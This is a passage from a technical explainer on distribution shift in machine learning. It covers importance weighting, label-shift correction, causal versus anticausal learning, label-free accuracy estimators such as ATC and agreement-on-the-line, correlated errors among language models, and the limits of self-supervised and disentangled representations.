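Matching features also causes errors when the classes occur at different rates in the two distributions. Suppose 10% of source patients and 40% of target patients have influenza. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any head will diagnose influenza equally often in both. A head that diagnoses it in 10% of patients, for example, must be wrong about at least 30% of the target patients. Whatever the rate of diagnosis, the error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind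 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Their bound is looser in this example, at 4.6%, and they acknowledge that it isn't always the tightest.

They also trained networks to match features between three collections of handwritten and photographed digits. In the four adaptation tasks they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. The fall fits the theory, because the digits occurred in different proportions in the three collections. The different proportions may not be the only cause, though, because the network could also have matched one digit with another, as in the first example.

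Zhao and colleagues also give a more hopeful bound, which replaces λ with the difference between the source and target labelling rules. They infer that under covariate shift, matched inputs and a low source error are enough for a low target error. The street is a counterexample to this claim as stated, because one labelling rule covers both sides but the target error is 100%. The claim does hold if the true labelling rule belongs to H, but the street's alternation of shade and sun is not in H.

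### Reweighting the source examples

Covariate shift is much more useful when the supports overlap and the source sample covers the target inputs reasonably well. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of the inputs in group A and 30% of those in group B. The source is 80% group A and 20% group B, and the target has the opposite proportions. The error rates are then:

source: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

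target: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

A developer with no target labels can still recover the second figure. Unlabelled target inputs show how common each group is in the target. Dividing each group's share of the target by its share of the source gives a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for group A and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for group B. In 1,000 labelled source examples, the model makes 40 errors in group A and 60 in group B. The weighted total is 40 × 0.25 + 60 × 4 = 250 errors, an error rate of 25%.

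This is importance weighting, and it works for any loss:

R_target(f) = E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from P_source and w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Multiplying by w(x) replaces P_source(x) with P_target(x), and covariate shift guarantees that the remaining factor, P(y | x), is already right. The same weights can guide training. Suppose a second model has an error rate of 10% in group A and 15% in group B:

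| Model | Group A | Group B | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Second | 10% | 15% | 11% | 14% |

With the weights, the developer would choose the second model instead of the first, and the second is much better on the target. So unlabelled inputs can improve a model's answers by showing which mistakes matter most, without changing anyone's estimate of the right label for any particular input.

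The weight is the same ratio that gives the best possible detector when the developer knows the OOD distribution. This links detection to generalisation, but the link fails where detection is easiest. If the supports do not overlap, a perfect detector exists, but every labelled source example has a weight of zero and so contributes nothing to training.

Large weights also reduce precision well before that point. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted examples above give about as much precision as 308 labelled examples from the target. If group B made up only 1% of the source, its weight would be 80, and the 1,000 examples would give about as much precision as 16 from the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues regard the sample sizes that weighting needs as very unrealistic. That judgement seems fair for raw images, but less so for a handful of known groups, such as hospitals or age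 bands.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But in some settings unlabelled target inputs provably help, because they can make up most of those examples and the labelled source sample can be of an ordinary size.

Weighting can also make a good model worse when covariate shift does not hold. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show this with two tasks that the developer cannot tell apart. In both, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their right label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The developer can use only rules that assign 1 below a threshold and 0 above it.

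Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of the source inputs but answers 0 for every target input. With weights, only the source inputs above 0.9 count, so the threshold moves to 1 and the rule answers 1 for every target input. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to 0% in the first task, where the target labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, but raises it from 0% to 100% in the second, where they are 0. No test on the available data could distinguish the two tasks, which is why *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) calls covariate shift an untestable assumption.

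### Inferring how common each label is

Under label shift, unlabelled inputs can change the right answer for an individual input. Recall that 80% of people with influenza cough and 20% of people without it do. If a share π of this month's patients have influenza, the share who cough is:

0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.6π

A clinic that finds 44% of its patients coughing can solve this to get π = 0.4. The probability that a coughing patient has influenza is then 73%, compared with 31% in a month when π is 0.1. The clinic can update this probability using only the new month's symptoms, but it needs labelled patients from earlier months to get the figures of 80% and 20%.

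The calculation works only if the symptom is more common in one group than in the other. If half of each group coughed, half of all patients would cough whatever the value of π. With more classes, the developer needs enough different symptoms to ensure that no two sets of label proportions produce the same distribution of inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call this property injectivity in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*.

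The correction also assumes that influenza causes coughing as often as before and that coughing is no more common among everyone else. Suppose influenza has stayed at 10%, but a cold is going round and 40% of people without influenza now cough. The share of patients coughing is 0.08 + 0.36 = 44%, the same as in the previous example, but a coughing patient now has influenza with probability 18%. The clinic would have raised its estimate from 31% to 73% when it should have lowered it. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest ways to work out which part of the process has changed, but they call these rough ideas, and each depends on further assumptions about the form of the distributions.

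### Clusters that share a label

The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. A developer can then find the clusters from unlabelled inputs and needs only one label from each. If 10,000 tissue patches fall into two clusters, for example, one labelled patch from each determines the labels of all the others. Those labels are necessary because there are 2^k ways to assign two classes to k clusters. A closely related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes lies where inputs are rare.

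Under these assumptions, a learner can extend labels to regions that the source doesn't cover. For example, if a collection of road photographs runs from noon through dusk to night, the cars may form one continuous cluster, and the learner can extend the labels from the daytime pictures along it. In the two-worlds proof, these assumptions would exclude world B, where the labels change abruptly in the middle of the cluster.

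But whether the cluster assumption leads to the right label for the cow on sand depends on the representation. If the features mostly capture shape, the picture falls in the same cluster as the cows on grass. If they mostly capture background, it falls in the same cluster as the camels and gets the wrong label.

The assumption can also fail when the features are good. Suppose two equally common classes have inputs that follow normal distributions with means of −0.8 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 0, with an error rate of 21%. But the combined distribution has a single peak at 0, so inputs are most common where the boundary should be. A method that places the boundary where inputs are sparse would move it towards one of the tails, where the error rate approaches 50%. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen,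 Mey and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier result that unlabelled data can reduce accuracy even in simple cases of this kind.

### Whether the label causes the input

Schölkopf and colleagues offer a way to predict when P(x) is informative about P(y | x). They assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect contain no information about each other. In a formal version, the shortest description of both together is no shorter than their shortest separate descriptions combined. This differs from statistical independence between cause and effect, which can still be strongly correlated.

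Predicting how a cell will splice a genetic sequence means predicting an effect from its cause. Species have different sequences, but their splicing machinery is much the same. More unlabelled sequences show which ones are common, but if the splicing mechanism is independent of the distribution of sequences, they reveal nothing about how the cell splices any of them. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning is pointless for such tasks. However, covariate shift is a reasonable assumption, because the labelling rule should stay the same when the inputs change.

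Recognising a handwritten digit means predicting a cause from its effect. The writer intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. The distribution of images is therefore a mixture of the images that each digit produces:

P(x) = Σ_y P(y) · P(x | y)

The components of this mixture also determine P(y | x), so an estimate of P(x) can help estimate the right labels. If each digit produces a fairly distinct set of shapes, the shapes form clusters. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal, and the influenza example is also anticausal.

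Observations of an effect can be enough to work out how it depends on its cause. Suppose someone sets a lamp's dial at random between 0 and 1, with every setting equally likely, and the brightness is the square of the setting. Half of the brightness readings are then below 0.25. An observer who sees only the readings, but knows that the settings are evenly spread and that a higher setting makes the lamp brighter, can infer that a brightness of 0.25 corresponds to a setting of 0.5, because half of the settings are below 0.5. Repeating this for every brightness recovers the whole rule without any labelled pairs. A list of dial settings alone, however, does not show whether the brightness is the square of the setting or its cube.

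Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, study increasing functions like this one. They prove that unlabelled inputs help to fill in the function between known points if and only if the inputs and the function violate a mathematical version of the independence condition. They expect such a violation only when the input is the effect. The observer of the lamp still needed to know how people set the dial, because the same method would give the wrong rule if people preferred low settings.

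To test the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction and checked where unlabelled data had helped. The clearest results came from 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven that they judged to be anticausal (p = 0.0156), and usually made little difference on the nine they judged to be causal (p = 0.65). These results are encouraging but weak, because 0.0156 is the smallest p-value the test can produce with seven datasets, and finding no significant effect on nine others does not show that there is none. Of the two classification studies, one contained only one causal dataset and the other only three. Schölkopf and colleagues also acknowledged that their sorting was subjective.

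Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss the objection that some semi-supervised methods provably improve on their supervised versions whatever the causal direction. They reply that their argument concerns estimates of P(y | x), while these proofs concern average loss. Knowing which inputs are common can reduce average loss by showing where accuracy matters most, as in the choice between the two models above. This is especially useful when no rule in the class fits everywhere. The reply answers the objection but limits the theory to estimates of P(y | x), while most developers care about average loss.

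Independence may also fail if two mechanisms evolved together or if a hidden common cause influences both the inputs and the labels. Schölkopf and colleagues put datasets with a hidden common cause in the same group as the anticausal ones, which makes the prediction less likely to be wrong but also less specific.

In many real tasks, the inputs include both causes and effects of the label. A doctor might predict heart disease from age, which is a cause, and test results, which are effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the useful information in unlabelled records is then how the effects vary for given causes, P(effects | causes). Their method fits a function from causes to effects for each class, then assigns each patient to the class whose function fits better.

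With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, their method reached 71.9% accuracy on heart disease, compared with 52.6% for ordinary logistic regression. A standard semi-supervised method that ignores causal direction did slightly better, at 74.6%. But on one artificial dataset it reduced accuracy from 96.8% to 86.5%, while theirs raised it to 98.0%. A third method, which assumed a specific form for the distributions, did well on artificial data of that form, but on heart disease, adding unlabelled patients reduced its accuracy from 55.0% to 51.8%.

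The causal direction is not always clear either. A tumour causes the appearance of a tissue patch, so diagnosis looks anticausal. But the labels in the dataset come from pathologists who looked at the patches, which makes the image a cause of the label. If the pathologists are nearly always right, the anticausal description is probably more useful. If they often disagree, the labels partly reflect their habits of judgement, and unlabelled patches contain no information about those habits.

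Schölkopf and colleagues' case for semi-supervised learning concerns unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the labelled ones. When the target distribution has shifted, the anticausal direction helps most directly if P(x | y) stays the same and only the label proportions change. A new scanner changes P(x | y), because the same tumour produces a different image. The patches may still form two clusters, but the developer needs a reason to believe that the new scanner's tumour cluster is the one closer to the old scanner's tumour cluster.

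## Estimating how often a model is wrong without labels

A hospital would benefit from knowing how many patches from its new scanner a model gets wrong, even if it cannot tell which ones. An error rate of 5% might be acceptable, while 30% would be a reason to switch the model off. Unsupervised risk estimation is the task of estimating this rate from unlabelled inputs. It falls between detection and generalisation, because the error rate depends on the right answers but the goal is only to estimate how often the model gives them.

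*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on AI accidents, recommended research on estimating a model's error rate without labels and credited earlier work with formulating the problem. It argued that such estimates might still be possible after a shift too large for anyone to expect accurate answers, because the estimator would then only have to report a high error rate.

### Three predictors and no labels

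One approach uses the fact that accurate predictors tend to agree. Consider a problem with two equally common classes, coded +1 and −1, and three predictors, each as accurate on one class as on the other. Their errors are independent given the true label. The product of two predictors' answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the average product can be computed without labels. Suppose this average is 0.48 for the first and second predictors, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third.

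If the first predictor has accuracy a, its answer multiplied by the right label averages a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. The same holds for the others, with accuracies b and c. The label multiplied by itself is always 1, so it cancels when two answers are multiplied together, and independence allows the averages to be multiplied:

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.48

(2a − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.32

(2b − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives:

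(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first predictor's accuracy is either 90% or 10%. If it does better than chance, the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Otherwise they are 10%, 20% and 30%. Reversing every label leaves the products unchanged, as in the two-worlds proof, so choosing between these solutions requires information from outside the data.

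Two predictors are not enough to determine their accuracies, because an average product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. If both predictors beat chance, that average still implies that each is at least 74% accurate.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends this idea to many classes, unequal class proportions and losses other than the error rate. The method requires that the input splits into three parts that are independent given the label, and that the model's loss is a sum of contributions from the parts. Averages over pairs and triples of these contributions determine the loss, up to a relabelling of the classes. The method does not require covariate shift or any overlap between the source and the target.

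They tested it on digit images built to satisfy the assumption, each combining pixels from three separate pictures of the same digit. They trained a model on these images, then dimmed the test images by varying amounts, and the method estimated the model's loss accurately. This shows the method works when its assumption holds, but real photographs don't come in three independent parts.

### Mistakes that predictors share

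Suppose all three predictors tell cows from camels by the background. They always agree, so every average product is 1 and the calculation gives an accuracy of 100%. But all three are wrong on every picture of a cow on sand or a camel on grass. If half of the pictures have these misleading backgrounds, the true accuracy is 50%, and neither solution of the equation (100% or 0%) is correct.

A smaller shared weakness also causes a large error in the estimate. Suppose each predictor is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the pictures, with independent errors, but all three are wrong on the remaining fifth. Their accuracy is 72%. Each average product is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.712, which gives an estimate of 92%. The products would be the same if all three were right on the remaining fifth, and their accuracy would then be 92%.

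The calculation can overestimate accuracy even when the predictors don't share a spurious feature. Suppose half of the inputs are so easy that every predictor gets them right, and the other half are so hard that each predictor guesses independently. The true accuracy is then 75%, but the calculation gives 85%. Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge that independence is the most restrictive part of their method. They show how to handle some dependence, such as that caused by different ways of writing a 4, but leave the general case open.

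### Counting low-confidence answers

Most developers do not have three independent predictors, but they do have the model's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses it to estimate the error rate, with a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 held-out source images wrong. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that 80 of the 1,000 images fall below it. If 200 of 1,000 unlabelled target images fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate on the target is 20%.

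The 80 images below the threshold need not be the 80 that the model gets wrong. The count is right if the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it. The threshold is chosen to make these numbers equal on the source, but they may differ on the target.

Garg and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that relies partly on a spurious feature. A version with cows and camels shows how ATC can succeed and fail. Suppose each image has a score for how clear the animal's shape is, and the scores are spread evenly between 1 and 9. The background adds 3 to the score if it is typical of the animal shown and subtracts 3 if it is typical of the other animal. The classifier is right if the total is positive, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from 0.

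When the background is misleading, the classifier is wrong if the clarity is below 3, which happens a quarter of the time. If 10% of source pictures have misleading backgrounds, the error rate is 2.5%. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 1 from zero, because 2.5% of source pictures have totals that close to zero. If 60% of target pictures have misleading backgrounds, the true error rate and the estimate both rise to 15%. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in their version of this example however common the misleading feature becomes.

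Now suppose the target pictures are also blurred, so clarity varies only between 1 and 3. The classifier gets every picture with a misleading background wrong, so its error rate is 60%. But only half of those pictures have totals within 1 of zero, so ATC estimates 30%.

In the 2022 experiments, ATC's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural shifts from ImageNet, 3.9 points for corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 7.1 points for online comments. (These figures are for the version that measures confidence by entropy, after calibration on source data.) The errors were much larger when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, from 6.6 to 18.3 points over four datasets. The best rival method on each dataset was off by 20.6 to 29.3 points.

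### Agreement on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* found that when many models' target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. A developer who knew the line could estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but finding the line seemed to require target labels.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way round this for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on the source and on the target, which requires no labels. When the networks' source and target accuracies lay on a line, so did their rates of agreement, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The researchers do not have a full explanation for this pattern.

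The method first fits the line to the rates of agreement, then applies it to accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + intercept

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a point on a standard normal distribution, which makes the relationship closer to linear. For CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the source has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line predicts 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted with target labels gives 87.9%.

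A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the network in question agrees with each of the others. The table compares its average error with ATC's, in percentage points. An R² of 1 means that the rates of agreement lie exactly on a line:

| Target | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
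| ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tissue patches from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

The low R² values on the last two datasets are a correct sign that the estimates are less reliable. Baek and colleagues present this signal as the method's main advantage, since ATC has no equivalent. But a high R² does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement points lay almost exactly on a line, but its slope differed from that of the accuracy line (0.839 against 0.768), and the estimate was off by nearly 4 points.

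These early results probably made the methods look more reliable than they are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators, including ATC and agreement-on-the-line, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most did well on artificially corrupted images, the kind of shift that earlier studies had used most, but they generally failed on natural shifts. The comparison used rank correlation, so the estimators often failed even to put accuracies in the right order.

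The accuracy of the estimate also depends on details of the method, such as the confidence score used. In a cardiac imaging test with synthetic shifts, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an average error of 3.2 points for ATC with the maximum softmax probability and 18.8 points with energy. A class-specific version of ATC reduced the error with energy to 4.5 points.

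*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimators are unreliable because they depend on the model under test. It adds evidence from a large pre-trained model, which should help if that model makes different mistakes.

### Language models that fail together

Some early evidence on language models was encouraging. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that question-answering models fine-tuned from different base models lay on the same accuracy line, and that the agreement line closely matched it. The paper suggests that the base models' training texts were similar. Similar training texts are also a reason to expect the models to make the same mistakes, and any method that assumes independent errors would count those shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

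*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

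Some of this dependence might come from difficulty alone, as in the example with easy and hard inputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of difficulty from other causes of dependence, using labelled items. It simulates how accurate a panel's majority vote would be if its members erred independently given the right label and the item's difficulty, then compares this with the real vote's accuracy. The title suggests that the judges' errors overlapped so much that nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

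Developers often estimate accuracy without labels by using one language model as a judge to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a higher correlation among the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, a significant difference disappeared once they accounted for shared errors.

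The same level of confidence can also correspond to different accuracy on different sets of questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests label-free ways of adjusting a language model's confidence. One version, based on the probabilities of the model's words, did well on familiar data but was worse than the unadjusted probabilities when calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another. A threshold like ATC's could fail for the same reason.

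### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, the source distribution, the unlabelled target distribution and the assumptions about the shift determine its target accuracy only if they also determine the target labels. Suppose an estimator gave the exact accuracy of any classifier on 1,000 target images. A developer could change the classifier's answer for one image and run the estimator again. If the estimate rose by 0.1 percentage points, the new answer would be right. Repeating this for every image and every possible answer would reveal all the labels.

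So an estimator that works for every classifier is as hard to build as a classifier that is always right. An estimator can still work for particular models whose errors satisfy some assumption, so this does not contradict the hope in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The three-predictor calculation gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without identifying which answers are wrong.

The assumption has to be the right one, though. Recall the clinic where 10% of patients had influenza, 80% of people with influenza coughed and 20% of the others did. Suppose it diagnoses influenza in everyone who coughs and nobody else, which gives an error rate of 20%. The next month, the share of patients who cough rises from 26% to 44%. Under label shift, more patients have influenza and the error rate is still 20%. Under covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to have influenza as before, so the error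 rate rises to 32%. The source data and the new month's symptoms are identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both kinds of shift.

### What a user can check

A user can test some assumptions without labels, such as the assumption that predictors make independent errors. Four predictors have six average pairwise products but only four unknown accuracies. If their errors are independent, the product for predictors 1 and 2 times the product for 3 and 4 must equal the product for 1 and 3 times the product for 2 and 4. A large difference shows that the assumption is false. But four predictors that all judge by the background pass the test, because they always agree and every product is 1.

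The same problem affects the check on the agreement line. If every network classifies pictures by their background and makes a few random errors, the networks agree as often on pictures of cows on sand as on the training pictures. The line therefore predicts no loss of accuracy, although nearly every answer on the sand pictures is wrong.

A user who cares most about avoiding overestimates can use a lower bound on accuracy instead of a best guess. *ODD* (2025) derives such bounds from disagreement between classifiers and reports how often the predicted accuracy is no higher than the true accuracy. This rate is useful for safety, but it was measured on the shifts tested and may not hold for a new one.

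The most dependable check is to label a random sample from the target. If the true error rate is 20%, 100 labels estimate it to within about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 400 to within about 4. So 100 labels would usually reveal an error as large as ATC's 12 points on tissue patches. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that combines a small labelled sample with unlabelled inputs.

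Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that the predictors share. Inputs on which all the predictors agree are a good place to look. In the earlier example, where the estimate was 92% and the true accuracy was 72%, about a quarter of the unanimous answers are wrong, but fewer than one in a thousand would be if the errors were independent. Labelling 20 randomly chosen pictures on which the predictors all agree would almost certainly reveal a mistake, and even one would be strong evidence against the estimate.

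## Features learned without labels and how well they carry over

Learning features without labels might lower a model's error rate. A classifier needs to represent only what predicts its training labels, so if the grass is enough to tell cows from camels, training does little to make the network represent the animal's shape. A self-supervised task depends on more of the picture, so a network trained on it may represent both shape and background. The shape would then still be available when the background became misleading.

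In *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) describe training with labels as target-driven and training without them as input-driven. They tested this argument on images in which two features are perfectly correlated.

### A digit beside a photograph

Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the source data, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane, so either half is enough to predict the label. In the OOD data, the pairing is random.

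The researchers trained eight networks on the source images. Three used self-supervised methods that match two altered versions of a picture. Four were autoencoders, and one was an ordinary classifier. The researchers then froze each representation and trained two linear heads on it, one with labelled source images and one with labelled OOD images. They call the difference between the two heads' accuracy on OOD images the linear head bias, so subtracting it from the second head's accuracy gives the first head's. The results for recognising the photograph in OOD images were as follows:

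| Representation | Head trained on OOD labels | Linear head bias | Head trained on source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (average of three) | 86.1% | 34.8 points | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder (average of four) | 79.9% | 29.3 points | 50.6% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 0.8 points | 50.7% |

With source labels alone, all three kinds of representation did about as badly as guessing, which scores 50%, presumably because the heads relied on the digit. Training without labels had preserved information about the photograph, but the source labels did not train the head to use it. The OOD labels did, because they came from images in which the digit and the photograph often did not match.

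The same self-supervised features worked equally well for the opposite task, with a head trained to name the digit correct on 99.8% of OOD images. The representation does not identify the photograph as the relevant half of the image.

A linear head could not recover the photograph's features from the supervised representation, but a more flexible head might have recovered some. The test therefore does not establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the representation lacked those features altogether.

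They repeated the experiment with coloured shapes, where colour perfectly predicted shape in the source data. Guessing would score 33.3%. Heads trained on OOD labels recognised 82.7% of shapes with self-supervised features, 52.5% with autoencoder features and 44.0% with supervised features. Heads trained on source labels scored about 33% with all three.

The advantage of self-supervision disappeared when colour and shape were no longer perfectly correlated. At correlations of 0.75 or less, heads trained on OOD labels recognised the shapes perfectly with either supervised or self-supervised features. Exceptions in the source data evidently led the supervised classifier to represent shape.

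### Hospitals and satellites

Exact ties are unusual in practice, so the results on real shifts are a better guide to how much a developer would gain. Shi and colleagues used the tissue patches and satellite images from WILDS. They trained every representation on source images only, unlike methods that pre-train on unlabelled images from the target. The table gives average accuracy for the tissue patches and the worst region's accuracy for the satellite images:

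| Target | Representation | Head trained on OOD labels | Head trained on source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital | Self-supervised | 89.8% | 81.0% |
| New hospital | Autoencoder | 86.9% | 55.2% |
| New hospital | Supervised | 86.8% | 79.4% |
| Satellite images | Self-supervised | 29.6% | 22.3% |
| Satellite images | Autoencoder | 22.8% | 15.5% |
| Satellite images | Supervised | 35.6% | 28.7% |

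Self-supervised features were slightly better at the new hospital and clearly worse on satellite images. The hospital result also depended on the method, since the three self-supervised methods scored between 86.7% and 92.7% with OOD labels.

The OOD heads used a tenth of the original test set, which Shi and colleagues call a small amount of data. For the tissue task, that is about 8,500 labelled patches from the new hospital. A developer with that many labels could also retrain the whole supervised network, but the experiment did not test that option.

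Shi and colleagues put more weight on shift sensitivity, which is source accuracy with the source head minus OOD accuracy with the OOD head. On satellite images it was 37.7 points for the supervised network and 9.1 for the self-supervised ones, and they warn that a large drop could be dangerous in use. But these figures imply source accuracies of 73.3% and 38.7%. The supervised network started with much higher accuracy and was still six points more accurate out of distribution. A network that guessed at random everywhere would have a shift sensitivity of zero. A small drop is useful because it makes source accuracy a better guide to OOD accuracy, but it is a poor reason to choose the less accurate network.

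The researchers also selected training patches so that the hospital predicted the label exactly. When the head was trained on OOD labels, accuracy at the new hospital was 80.9% for self-supervised features, 83.1% for autoencoder features and 73.4% for supervised features. Supervised features trailed self-supervised ones by 7.5 points, up from 3 without this selection, which fits the results on digits and shapes.

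### What self-supervision discards

The argument that features learned without labels should carry over well assumes that the network represents nearly everything in the picture. Autoencoders come closest to this because they are trained to reconstruct the picture, but they can use up much of their capacity on fine detail. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why autoencoders did poorly on satellite images.

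Methods that match two altered versions of a picture, called views, preserve less. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, work out what survives in a simplified version of this training. Take a feature f with mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. Its stability is its correlation between two views, x₁ and x₂, of the same picture:

stability of f = E[f(x₁) f(x₂)]

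The network can represent r features, which must be uncorrelated with each other, and training maximises their total stability. Luthra and colleagues prove that the best solution represents the r most stable features and discards the rest.

Suppose the pictures are faces and the developer randomly recolours each view. Smiling might have a stability of 0.9, wearing glasses 0.8 and hair colour 0.1. If these attributes are independent and the network has room for two features, it will represent smiling and glasses. A later task that needs hair colour will fail, even if the original photographs show it clearly.

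Luthra and colleagues use a quantity B to measure how much information about a task the features keep. For two equally common classes that the picture fully determines, B is the share of the label's variance that a weighted sum of the features can explain. If a developer labels m examples of each class and assigns each new picture to the class with the nearer average, the error rate is at most about 1 − B + r/m, where r is the number of features. With B = 0.9, 100 features and 1,000 examples per class, the bound is about 20%. More labels reduce only r/m, so if B is 0.1, the bound stays above 90% and guarantees nothing useful. The bound assumes that the labelled examples and the test pictures come from the same distribution.

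The choice of alterations therefore supplies some of the information that labels would otherwise provide. Shi and colleagues left random recolouring out of their experiment with coloured shapes because one of the tasks was to recognise colour. An alteration can also have unintended effects. A random crop of a photo of a cow may miss the cow but still contain grass, which would make the background more stable across crops than the animal's shape.

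### Why inputs alone do not separate the factors

A representation can preserve both shape and background but mix them in the same features. If one feature tracked the shape and another the background, a developer could delete the background feature. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as the background, changes only one feature.

Suppose a picture depends on a shape score s₁ and a background score s₂, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two mixed scores:

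u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The mixed scores u and v are also independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a program could draw them at random, work out s₁ and s₂ from them and produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. Suppose a cow on grass has scores s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1, and moving it to sand changes s₂ to −1. Then u falls from 1.41 to 0 and v rises from 0 to 1.41. Deleting either mixed score would remove part of the shape and leave part of the background. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where any rotation of normal factors fits the data equally well.

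Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a much more general result. For any two or more independent factors that have a density, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old. One way is to convert each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the results and convert them back. The original and mixed factors can generate the same pictures, so a method trained only on the pictures cannot tell which set is real. As in the two-worlds proof, more unlabelled data does not help.

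*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers arbitrary datasets and does not account for any structure that real ones may have. A method could still favour the right factors in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods do by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images.

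The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A developer could try many seeds and keep the best model, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify it without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on a different dataset in only 59.3% of trials. Higher scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed for a later task, though they advise caution about this last result because few of their models were well disentangled.

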